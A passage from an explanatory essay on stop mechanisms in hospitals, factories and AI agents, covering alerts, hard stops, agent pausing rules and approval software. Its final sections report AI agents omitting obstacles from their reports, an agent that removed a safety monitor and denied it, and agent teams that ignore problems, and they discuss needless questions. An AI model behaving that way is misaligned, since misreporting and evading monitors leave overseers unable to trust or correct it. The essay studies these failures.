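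A hospital in Vancouver, Canada, introduced an even simpler stop in April 2008, according to *A systematic review on the effectiveness of implementation strategies to postpone elective caesarean sections* (Prediger, Heu-Parvaresch and colleagues, 2021). The clerk who booked the operating room began requiring confirmation that the pregnancy would have reached 39 weeks by the date of the operation. Before that, the attending physician chose the date. The share of low-risk planned cesareans done before 39 weeks fell by 20 percentage points, and adjusting for the mothers' age, weight and earlier cesareans did not change the result.

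The clerk couldn't have judged whether a particular woman should deliver early, but didn't need to, because the rule depended on a date anyone could read. The clerk also controlled the booking, so a surgeon who disagreed had to persuade somebody to make an exception.

The 20 points may not all be due to the clerk. Prediger and colleagues also report that after England published a national guideline on the timing of planned cesareans in 2004, the share done at 39 weeks or later rose by 19 points, although no one was given new authority to refuse a booking. In Western Australia, the share changed by only 7 points after a similar guideline. The comparison is rough because these places started from different rates and the studies covered different periods, but doctors evidently can change their habits without a clerk to stop them. The review found that all ten programs it examined reduced early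 cesareans, but could not determine which type worked best.

### Following the rule too closely

A doctor can get past a rule that requires a medical reason by recording one. In Western Australia, the number of planned cesareans for medical reasons rose after the guideline, possibly because doctors consciously or unconsciously changed how they described their cases. Researchers studying Oregon's statewide hard stop assumed that it had affected documentation in a similar way. A clerk can check that a reason is on the form but usually can't tell whether it is true, so some of the reported decline in elective births may be due to changes in how doctors recorded them.

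People may also make the opposite mistake and apply the rule to patients it wasn't meant for. After Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston restricted early elective births, inductions that it considered non-elective also fell, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Some of the women who weren't induced may not have needed it, but others may have waited longer than was safe. William Barth, an obstetrician at Massachusetts General Hospital, told MDedge that such policies can make doctors or patients reluctant to go ahead with a medically necessary induction, and that delaying more births will inevitably mean more stillbirths.

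The largest study of this risk compared American births in 2008 and 2009 with those in 2011 and 2012, more than 14 million in all. Between the two periods, the Joint Commission adopted a quality measure aimed at early elective births. The Hospitalist reports that stillbirths rose but infant deaths fell by more, a net reduction of 0.8 deaths per 10,000 births. If the measure caused both changes, it saved about 280 lives a year overall, but some babies were stillborn who would have survived an earlier delivery. The 27-hospital comparison found no increase in stillbirths, but it was probably too small to detect one of this size.

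The benefits to babies also vary between studies. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that Oregon's hard stop cut elective inductions before 39 weeks from 4.0 to 2.5 percent but didn't improve outcomes for mothers or newborns. Infections of the membranes around the baby rose from 1.2 to 2.2 percent. A stop can therefore be followed almost every time and still do little good if its rule prevents less harm than expected.

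These results show that the rule needs a way to handle exceptions, but they aren't evidence against giving a clerk or a nurse authority. At Hopkins, the nurse could not stop an emergency insertion. A hospital in Honolulu let the head of the department approve inductions that didn't meet its criteria. The junior person then only has to check for the approval, and a senior doctor takes responsibility for the exception.

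### Isolating the effect of the authority

Most early-birth programs combined the stop with other measures, as the central-line programs did. A nine-hospital program that began around 2000 retrained doctors and nurses while policing their bookings, and early births fell from 28 percent of elective deliveries to under 10 percent within six months, according to MDedge's *Program Decreased Elective Deliveries Before 39 Weeks*. South Carolina came closer to separating the stop from other measures, starting a voluntary program that included education in 2011 and adding a hard stop in 2013. But hospitals there also had a financial reason to comply, because the state's Medicaid director had threatened to stop paying for early elective births and insurers covering 85 percent of births followed the new policy.

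Background trends are a problem here too. PatientCareLink's *Early Elective Delivery* (2016) reports that the American rate of early elective births fell from 17 percent in 2010 to 4.6 percent in 2013. Almost any policy a hospital introduced in those years would have looked successful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

An interrupted time series partly solves this by measuring the rate many times and checking whether it departs from its earlier trend when the policy starts. *Evaluation of a Tennessee statewide initiative to reduce early elective deliveries* used this method for 66 hospitals and found that the odds of an early elective birth dropped by 28 percent immediately after the program began, though the effect varied between groups of hospitals. The method can show that a program had an effect, but not which part of the program caused it.

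To isolate the effect of the authority to stop, a trial would have to give every ICU the same training, cart, checklist and feedback, then randomly choose the units where nurses could also halt an insertion. Nurses in the other units could still remind the doctor of a missed step, so the trial would measure what the power to stop adds to speaking up. This design would also be easier to justify ethically than one that asked nurses to watch violations in silence. If every unit eventually received the authority, in random order, hospitals might be more willing to take part, and the units still waiting would show any background trend, as they did in England.

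Violations would be the best outcome to measure, because infections are now too rare. A typical Michigan ICU had about 150 catheter days a month, so at Michigan's final rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter days, it would have only two or three infections a year. If the authority cut infections by a quarter, a trial would need about 90 such units in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If it cut violations from 25 to 15 percent of insertions, observers would need to watch only about 250 insertions in each group. Both numbers would have to be larger to allow for differences between units, but the second trial would be much cheaper.

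*The Impact of Bedside Behavior on Catheter-Related Bacteremia* (2004) shows why the choice of outcome matters. An earlier education program had reduced infections in an ICU, but when researchers audited bedside practice 18 months later, compliance was modest. A second program, aimed at behavior, improved every practice they had found deficient. Infections fell again, but not by enough to rule out chance, so researchers who counted only infections might have concluded that the second program did nothing.

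Later studies used stronger designs but did not test this question. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to the Michigan program. It found that hospitals in the program reduced infections faster than the background trend, which supports the program as a whole. PROHIBIT, a European study, also randomized hospitals. *Implementing an extensive central venous catheter bundle* (Raglio, van der Kooi and colleagues, 2013) describes how one of them, in Bergamo, Italy, introduced training courses for 260 staff, a new equipment kit and an updated protocol at the same time.

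*Efficacy of introducing a checklist to reduce central venous line associated bloodstream infections* (Wichmann, Belmar Campos and colleagues, 2018) came closer by studying what a checklist adds in Hamburg, where ICUs could already build on earlier packages of measures. But having a checklist doesn't give staff the authority to enforce it, and many English units used theirs only for audits. The most recent study, *Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Deng, Yue and colleagues, 2026), doesn't separate the checklist from the authority either. It compared results before and after five Chinese ICUs introduced a nurse-led flowchart for maintaining central lines. That design is weaker than the Hopkins study's, which at least had a second ICU for comparison.

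## When a machine makes the stop

When a sensor stops the work, nobody has to risk annoying a superior. Sakichi Toyoda's loom stopped when a thread broke, and no weaver had to justify the stop. But machines also stop when nothing is wrong, and a person still has to find out what happened and restart the work. Toyota planned for this when it extended andon to its automated machining lines. According to Lean Blog's account of Harada's book, the company divided each line into sections. If a part didn't move through its section as expected, a yellow light came on to call someone over, just as a worker's pull did.

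### Three machines at a time

The electronics company in Ballé's example reset its machines, three at a time, to stop at every defect instead of after about ten in a row. The old rule catches a machine that has failed completely but can miss one in poor condition. If a machine makes bad parts at random half the time, it will make about 2,000 parts on average, 1,000 of them bad, before ten bad ones come in a row.

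The maintenance team was probably right that the plant would have come to a halt if the company had reset every machine on the same day. Suppose the hall has 60 machines and six mechanics, each machine stops for a bad part twice per hour of running, and a mechanic needs ten minutes to deal with a stop. The mechanics could clear 36 stops an hour, which would keep about 18 machines running while the other 42 stood idle.

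With only three machines reset, there are at most six stops an hour, which one mechanic can handle. The other five mechanics can look for causes. If they get each machine down to one bad part every five hours, all 60 machines will stop only 12 times an hour, and two mechanics can handle that. The gradual start mattered because the plant could keep up with stops under the new rule only after it had removed most of the defects, and it needed spare mechanics to remove them.

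Starting small probably also helped win over the maintenance team, who had grumbled and expected little. The director in charge later repeated the exercise in the group's other plants and found there was a learning curve. Ballé gives no figures for defects or running time, so the evidence of success is anecdotal. Still, it suggests that many of the defects the company had treated as occasional bad luck had fixable causes.

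### A prescription that the computer blocks

Hospital software can stop a doctor's order in much the same way. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, pharmacists phoned doctors who prescribed both, but some doctors kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a stronger measure. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010.

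The trial began in August 2006 at two of the university's hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to either the usual phone call or a pop-up that blocked the order. Penn Medicine calls the pop-up a "nearly hard stop" because doctors could get past it, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They recorded that reason for only seven alerts.

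The researchers counted a response as successful if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Doctors responded successfully to 57 percent of the 194 alerts in the blocked group. In the other group, the software silently recorded 148 orders that would have set off the pop-up, and 13.5 percent met the same standard. The block therefore led doctors to drop about 85 more orders than the phone call would have. Its effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

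The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment the block had delayed, and found four. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four seems to have been harmed by the delays, but the university's ethics board judged them serious enough to end the trial about a month early. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it objected to depriving the other group of it.

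The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about one patient in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefit outweighed the delays. A dropped order is only a sign that a patient may have avoided a bleed, and they would have had to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many bled. Some patients also need both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals were still receiving the combination when the trial was published, in some cases for good reasons.

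The design of the pop-up may have contributed to the delays. Its message offered the phone call only to doctors ordering the antibiotic. Doctors ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first, which didn't help if the patient needed both. A blocked order is also easy to forget. When a Toyota line stops, dozens of people notice and a team leader is already on the way, but when software rejects a prescription, nothing on the ward visibly changes and the doctor moves on to her next patient. A three-day delay would have been much less likely if each block had also alerted a pharmacist who had to resolve it within the hour.

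### How often doctors override warnings

Most prescribing alerts are soft stops, and doctors usually override them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and found a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

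Some warnings deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, too wide a range for an average to mean much. The reasons doctors enter don't show whether they were careless either, because the most common ones were similar to "Will monitor", which a doctor can type without reading the warning.

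People often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, meaning that staff see so many pointless alerts that they stop considering any of them. Doctors do see many alerts. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a report on a heart failure trial that used pop-ups to recruit patients, found that doctors saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on days when they saw the trial's alert.

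But *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews. Ray and colleagues argue that truly fatigued doctors would override every type of alert at about the same rate, so if the rates differ, doctors are still making distinctions, though perhaps poor ones. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline. The declining effect of the warfarin block may be an example, though dropping the order was not always the right response.

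By the first of these tests, the doctors in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* weren't simply fatigued. Their hospital's software had three levels of alert, which produced very different results.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
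| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The mandatory alerts had the highest interception rate, as one would expect of a hard stop, but the warnings accounted for about nine in ten intercepted prescriptions. If the hospital had switched off the reminders, its doctors would have seen 42 percent fewer alerts, and the system would have intercepted only about 1 percent fewer prescriptions. The figures don't measure how many interceptions benefited the patient.

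Doctors are also more likely to accept an alert that tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down the drugs slowly. Doctors accepted 63 percent of the alerts overall, but only 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, presumably because they thought the patient could tolerate it. They accepted 96 percent of the alerts for patients with no such history.

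*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* offers an explanation for why hospitals keep some alerts that they know achieve nothing. The administrators in the study considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. The clinicians who received the alerts considered them successful if they changed a patient's treatment. Administrators, who have the power to remove alerts, can therefore consider an alert successful even when every clinician dismisses it.

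### Why a good detector mostly stops good work

Even an accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if the fault is rare enough. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 parts, of which 100 are bad. A sensor catches 95 percent of the bad parts and wrongly stops the machine for 2 percent of the good ones. That makes 95 justified stops and 1,998 false ones (2 percent of 99,900), so only one stop in 22 is for a real fault.

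In general, if a share p of parts is bad, and the sensor stops for a share s of the bad parts and a share f of the good ones, the share of stops that are justified is:

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is very small, the result depends much more on f than on s. Raising s from 95 to 100 percent in the example adds only five justified stops, while halving f removes 999 false ones.

Now suppose the operators learn that nearly all the stops are false and begin to restart the machine without looking. If they check only one stop in five, roughly the rate at which doctors accept drug interaction warnings, and can't tell in advance which stops are real, they will find 19 of the 100 bad parts. The table compares this with a less sensitive sensor that stops for only 0.1 percent of good parts.

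| | Sensitive sensor | Selective sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad parts that cause a stop | 95 | 60 |
| False stops | 1,998 | 100 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 4.5% | 37.5% |
| Bad parts found if staff check every stop | 95 | 60 |
| Bad parts found if staff check one stop in five | 19 | 12 |

The sensitive sensor is better if staff respond to both sensors' stops in the same way, but they probably won't. Staff who find a real fault at more than a third of the selective sensor's stops have good reason to keep checking, and that sensor then catches 60 bad parts, compared with 19 for the sensitive one.

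The right choice also depends on how the loss from a stop compares with the harm it could prevent. By the break-even rule, a $60 halt to prevent a $600 repair is justified only if the chance of a real fault is at least 10 percent, so only the selective sensor is worth having. If the fault could kill a patient and a check takes a minute, a 4.5 percent chance is more than enough to justify checking, and a hospital should put its effort into making sure staff keep doing it.

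Hospitals face almost exactly these odds with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to predict it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the current version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 82 to 92 percent of the time, but most of its alerts were false.

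*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows that, at the threshold the researchers examined, 14.5 percent of the patients flagged by the same model had sepsis. But the model scores each patient repeatedly, and staff may have to respond each time. When every prediction was counted separately, only about 4 percent of alerts were right, or roughly one true alert for every 24 false ones. A hospital that looks only at the per-patient figure will underestimate how often its nurses answer false alarms. It could silence repeat alerts for a while after someone has examined the patient, but it might then miss a patient who gets worse during that time.

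### Trials of AI alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), by Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, tested whether clinicians comply when an AI system interrupts them. The system used a statistical model to pick out neurology patients at raised risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The researchers randomly assigned 596 appointments either to a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or to a small notice in the patient's record. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 42 percent of the appointments with a pop-up and 4 percent of those with a notice.

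The 42 percent probably overstates how many assessments took place. Clinicians documented one in only 22 percent of the appointments with a pop-up, about half as many as had said they would do it. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, but others may have clicked "yes" because it was the quickest way to close the window. The 22 percent was still well above the 8 percent that the same clinics had documented a year earlier.

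The base rate was low here too. The model estimated that the average flagged patient had about a 3 percent risk of attempting suicide in the following month, so even if that estimate was accurate, about 97 percent of these patients would not have made an attempt. Interrupting the clinician still seems reasonable, because asking a few questions is a small burden compared with a death.

Two large studies of AI alerts took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a serious concern. It is a soft stop, because the clinician must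 acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the work went into deciding when the tool should interrupt. At first it checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished each part of the record. This resembles Toyota's fixed-position stop. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. In one version, acknowledging a red alert could set off another check and another red alert.

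Penda then gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random. For the others it ran silently, recording the alerts they would have seen. At the start, between 35 and 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so the pop-ups were making little difference. Penda had colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how her rate compared with the others'. Unresolved alerts fell to 20 percent of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. Over the main period, independent physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, though the independent physicians didn't know which group a visit came from.

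Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favored the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

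An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent, and the panel thought their decision was unjustified in 72 percent.

False alarms can't explain most of this. By Korom and colleagues' figures, more than half of visits to these clinics without the tool involved a treatment error, so a red alert is far more likely to be right than a sepsis alert. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, but better advice from a newer model wouldn't have helped much, because clinicians were already disregarding at least some of GPT-4o's good advice. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage them to use the tool, and the earlier results suggest that such follow-up matters a great deal.

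Penda could instead make a red alert a hard stop. But the panel judged 4.2 percent of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, and by the end of the earlier study, about 35 percent of visits with the tool still produced a red alert at the first check. If every clinician had the tool and the same error rate applied to red alerts, a hard stop would hold up roughly 15 patients a day on bad advice. Someone with the authority to override the stop would have to do so quickly each time to avoid delays like those that ended the warfarin trial.

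## How AI agents pause and ask today

Penda's AI Consult could only interrupt a clinician, who then decided what to do. An AI agent does the work itself, so it can hold up the work by not taking the next step, as the Kaiser technologist and the chemotherapy nurse could.

According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, an agent works in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a program that opens web pages or runs code. The software adds the tool's response to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message with a flag that hands control back to the application.

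The flag has only two settings, continue and stop. An agent sets it to stop whether it has finished the job, needs an answer or has given up, so the user has to tell which from the message. A lit lamp on a Toyota line clearly signals a problem, but if an agent's message leaves the problem out, the user can easily mistake it for a report of success.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI added principles for agents to the Spec in September 2025. The company's *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant whose contract sets out the work. The agent may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should prefer steps it can undo, and minimize and disclose those it can't.

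An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, so OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an agent that deletes all the files. Before acting, the agent should work out which steps depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask about those as appropriate. A guess about whether to delete the files matters much more than a guess about whether to sort them by date or by type, because the user can sort them again.

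OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new text has five core values, and OpenAI calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

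*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new version, a model should check with users if it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should also ask for clarification where needed, or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, which is in effect a soft stop, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

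The Spec also has root rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers cannot override. In the 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy of rules fundamentally unchanged in 2026.

OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, which could weaken the pause because users can now explicitly waive the rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Letting users waive the rule makes sense for a programmer who wants an agent to wipe a test machine without asking, but it is riskier for someone who waives it out of impatience and then forgets.

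Two other additions rule out ways of avoiding a pause. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. An agent that convinced itself a database was fake would have no reason to ask before deleting it.

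Anthropic relies less on rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models and is used directly in training them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The practical advice is similar, though. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, and wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, since the moment before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude declines a task, it should do so openly instead of quietly handing over a worse version.

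The break-even formula shows why both companies treat irreversible steps differently from the rest. Suppose a wrong guess would cost $60 of work to redo. During the day, the user answers a question in two minutes, at a cost of $2, so the agent should ask if its guess has more than a 3 percent chance of being wrong. At midnight the user is asleep and waiting until morning costs $40, so the threshold rises to 67 percent and the agent should usually make its best guess and leave a note. But if a wrong guess would destroy $10,000 worth of data, the threshold is 0.4 percent even at midnight, and the agent should wait.

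The timing of a pause matters as much as the decision to pause. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from one database to another and halfway through begins to doubt that the user wanted this. If it stops at once, some customers are in the old database and some in the new, and staff may not know where to look. It would do better to raise the doubt before moving the first record, or to finish the current batch and then stop, much as a Toyota line carries the car to the end of the station. But if a fault is damaging every record it touches, the agent should stop immediately, as a loom does when a thread breaks.

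Written rules describe only what the developers want. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness in rules about pausing, because almost any model will ask before it deletes every file on a desktop. Useful examples would cover cases where a reasonable assistant might either ask or proceed.

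### How often agents stop, and how often users stop them

The best figures from ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more often as tasks became more complex, which is appropriate if harder tasks leave more room for misunderstanding.

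As users gained experience, they gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Newcomers let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent among the most experienced. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to step in when they see it going wrong.

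Most of the reasons for stopping were ordinary, as were most of the pulls that Ballé watched on Toyota lines. Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops, tried to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and sought approval for an action in 11 percent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments and may have asked needless questions. Product features also affect how often it pauses, since Claude Code has a mode in which it presents a plan before doing anything. The figures therefore measure only how often the agent pauses, and an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily more careful. They also come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

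Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8 percent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking for confirmation only before those actions would be a light burden for most users. But the estimate comes from a Claude model that classified each action, often with little information about the system around it. A command that looks harmless can be impossible to undo if the company keeps no backups.

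### Testing for missed and needless pauses

To test whether an agent pauses at the right times, researchers need tasks for which they already know whether a question is necessary. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made such tasks from real software problems, using a language model to shorten each description until important details were missing. Agents then worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who knew the missing details and could answer questions.

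The agents did much better on the vague tasks when they asked questions, but they struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones and tended to carry on unless encouraged to ask. How often they asked also depended on how strongly the instructions encouraged it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the test design is still good because it can detect both unnecessary questions and failures to ask.

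An agent that always asks a question would get full marks on a test made up only of vague tasks, and one that never asks would do well if all the tasks were clear. Even a balanced test can mislead, because vague and clear requests are unlikely to be equally common in practice. Suppose an agent judges correctly whether to ask 80 percent of the time for both kinds, which earns it 80 percent on the test, but only one real request in ten is too vague to act on. Out of 100 real requests, it will ask questions about eight of the ten vague ones and 18 of the 90 clear ones, so fewer than a third of its questions will be worth asking.

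Users may then learn to answer without thinking, as with false machine stops. If the agent asked needless questions on 5 percent of clear requests instead of 20 percent, only four or five needless questions would remain, and most of the questions it asked would be necessary. For an agent that handles payments, though, the two vague requests it acted on without asking may matter more than the needless questions.

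### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can also fail by not mentioning a problem it runs into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

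Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare this year's sales in twelve stores, and the file for one store is missing. The agent can stop and ask for the file, or compare the other eleven stores and say that one is missing. Either is useful. If it compares eleven without mentioning the missing store, the manager may close a store because of a wrong ranking. A test that checks only for improper actions would count this as good behavior, because the agent didn't exceed its authority or break anything.

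Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. In August 2026, two months before the larger rewrite, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude can simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than getting around a safeguard to finish it.

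The new models' omissions therefore look like a failure to follow an existing rule. A likely cause is training that rewards a model for finished work. If the people or programs that grade its answers score a confident report higher than one that admits a gap, training encourages the model to leave the gap out. OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish this cause, but the incentive would be the same as at the Ford and BMW plants where workers said only the numbers mattered.

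Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because the change took little effort and suggests that the models could recognize an obstacle and only needed a reminder to report it. The Johns Hopkins nurses similarly found it easier to intervene once the checklist had set the expectation. But an instruction in one product presumably doesn't protect people who use the same models through other software, whose developers would have to write their own.

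According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A false denial is worse than an omission, because a user can discover an unmentioned missing file by asking whether anything went wrong, but only if the agent answers truthfully. To catch a false denial, the user needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the software's log of every tool the agent called.

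According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec says a model must support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and make its actions easy to follow. It should also report any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and any disagreement it has with a decision. This gives the model a duty to speak up, much as Toyota obliged NUMMI's workers to stop the line, but doesn't yet ensure that the model will do so reliably.

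### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, with one planning the work and others carrying out the parts. These teams can act less safely than a single agent, even though more agents should mean more chances to notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined this gap in software and consulting tasks and traced much of it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and when a problem did come up, they more often ignored or deflected it.

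The researchers then tried several remedies. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or critique one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification, a written statement of what the team had to watch for.

Hospitals have the same problem, as the 22-hour operation at Memorial suggests. When everyone has permission to stop the work, sometimes no one feels that it's up to them to do it.

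The usual human explanations seem not to apply to the result for AI teams, because an agent has no job to lose and no surgeon to face the next day. It may have picked up the habits of human groups from the text it learned from, or it may treat work that a teammate has passed along as already checked. Either way, agents can ignore problems without being afraid. Reassuring them that they are free to speak up would therefore probably do less than giving one of them the job of speaking up, which is also how Toyota uses its team leaders.

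The group chat may have failed because it gave agents another place to raise a problem without changing who had to deal with it. A safety lead has its own task, which it can't finish by passing a message along. But if the other agents stop checking because there is a lead, the team depends on one agent noticing everything, and agents built on the same model may well share the lead's blind spots.

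### How software holds an agent

The pauses described so far depend on the model stopping on its own. Developers can also build a pause into the surrounding software, so that an action can't go ahead until somebody approves it. To do this, the software has to save the agent's place in the work, send the question to someone who can answer it, and restart the agent only when the answer arrives.

In LangGraph, for example, a widely used framework from LangChain for building agents, the developer writes an interrupt into a step of the program. When the agent reaches it, LangGraph saves the state of the work to a database under an identification number and passes the question to the application. The program can then shut down. When someone replies, hours or weeks later, the application sends the answer with the same number, and LangGraph loads the saved state and continues. If nobody replies,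 the agent stays stopped, as a Toyota line would.

LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its beginning rather than from the line where it stopped, which can surprise developers. If a step sends a customer an email and then asks the manager to approve a refund, the customer gets a second email when the manager answers. The risk is much the same as with Miller's half-tightened bolts. To avoid it, the developer has to put the question before the email or make the program check whether it has already sent the email.

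LangGraph leaves the choice of approver to the application. A developer can send the agent's question to a named manager with a deputy, which is similar to Toyota's use of team leaders. Sending it to a shared inbox repeats the problem with the hospital hotline that went to voicemail. The agent will wait for an answer either way, but with a shared inbox the work may never get done, and users will be tempted to switch off the approval.

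The approver also needs enough information to decide. Vellum's *The Permissions Model* describes the prompt that the company's AI assistant shows before every sensitive action. The prompt states in plain language what the assistant is asking to do, why, and whether this will change anything or only read it, and the user can allow or refuse the action. This is close to the VA's script for staff who stop the line. Vellum asks every time, not once per session, which is the safest policy in theory, but a user who approves 50 harmless requests in a day may barely read the next one. If they have the choice, many people may stop approving each action, as the experienced Claude Code users did.

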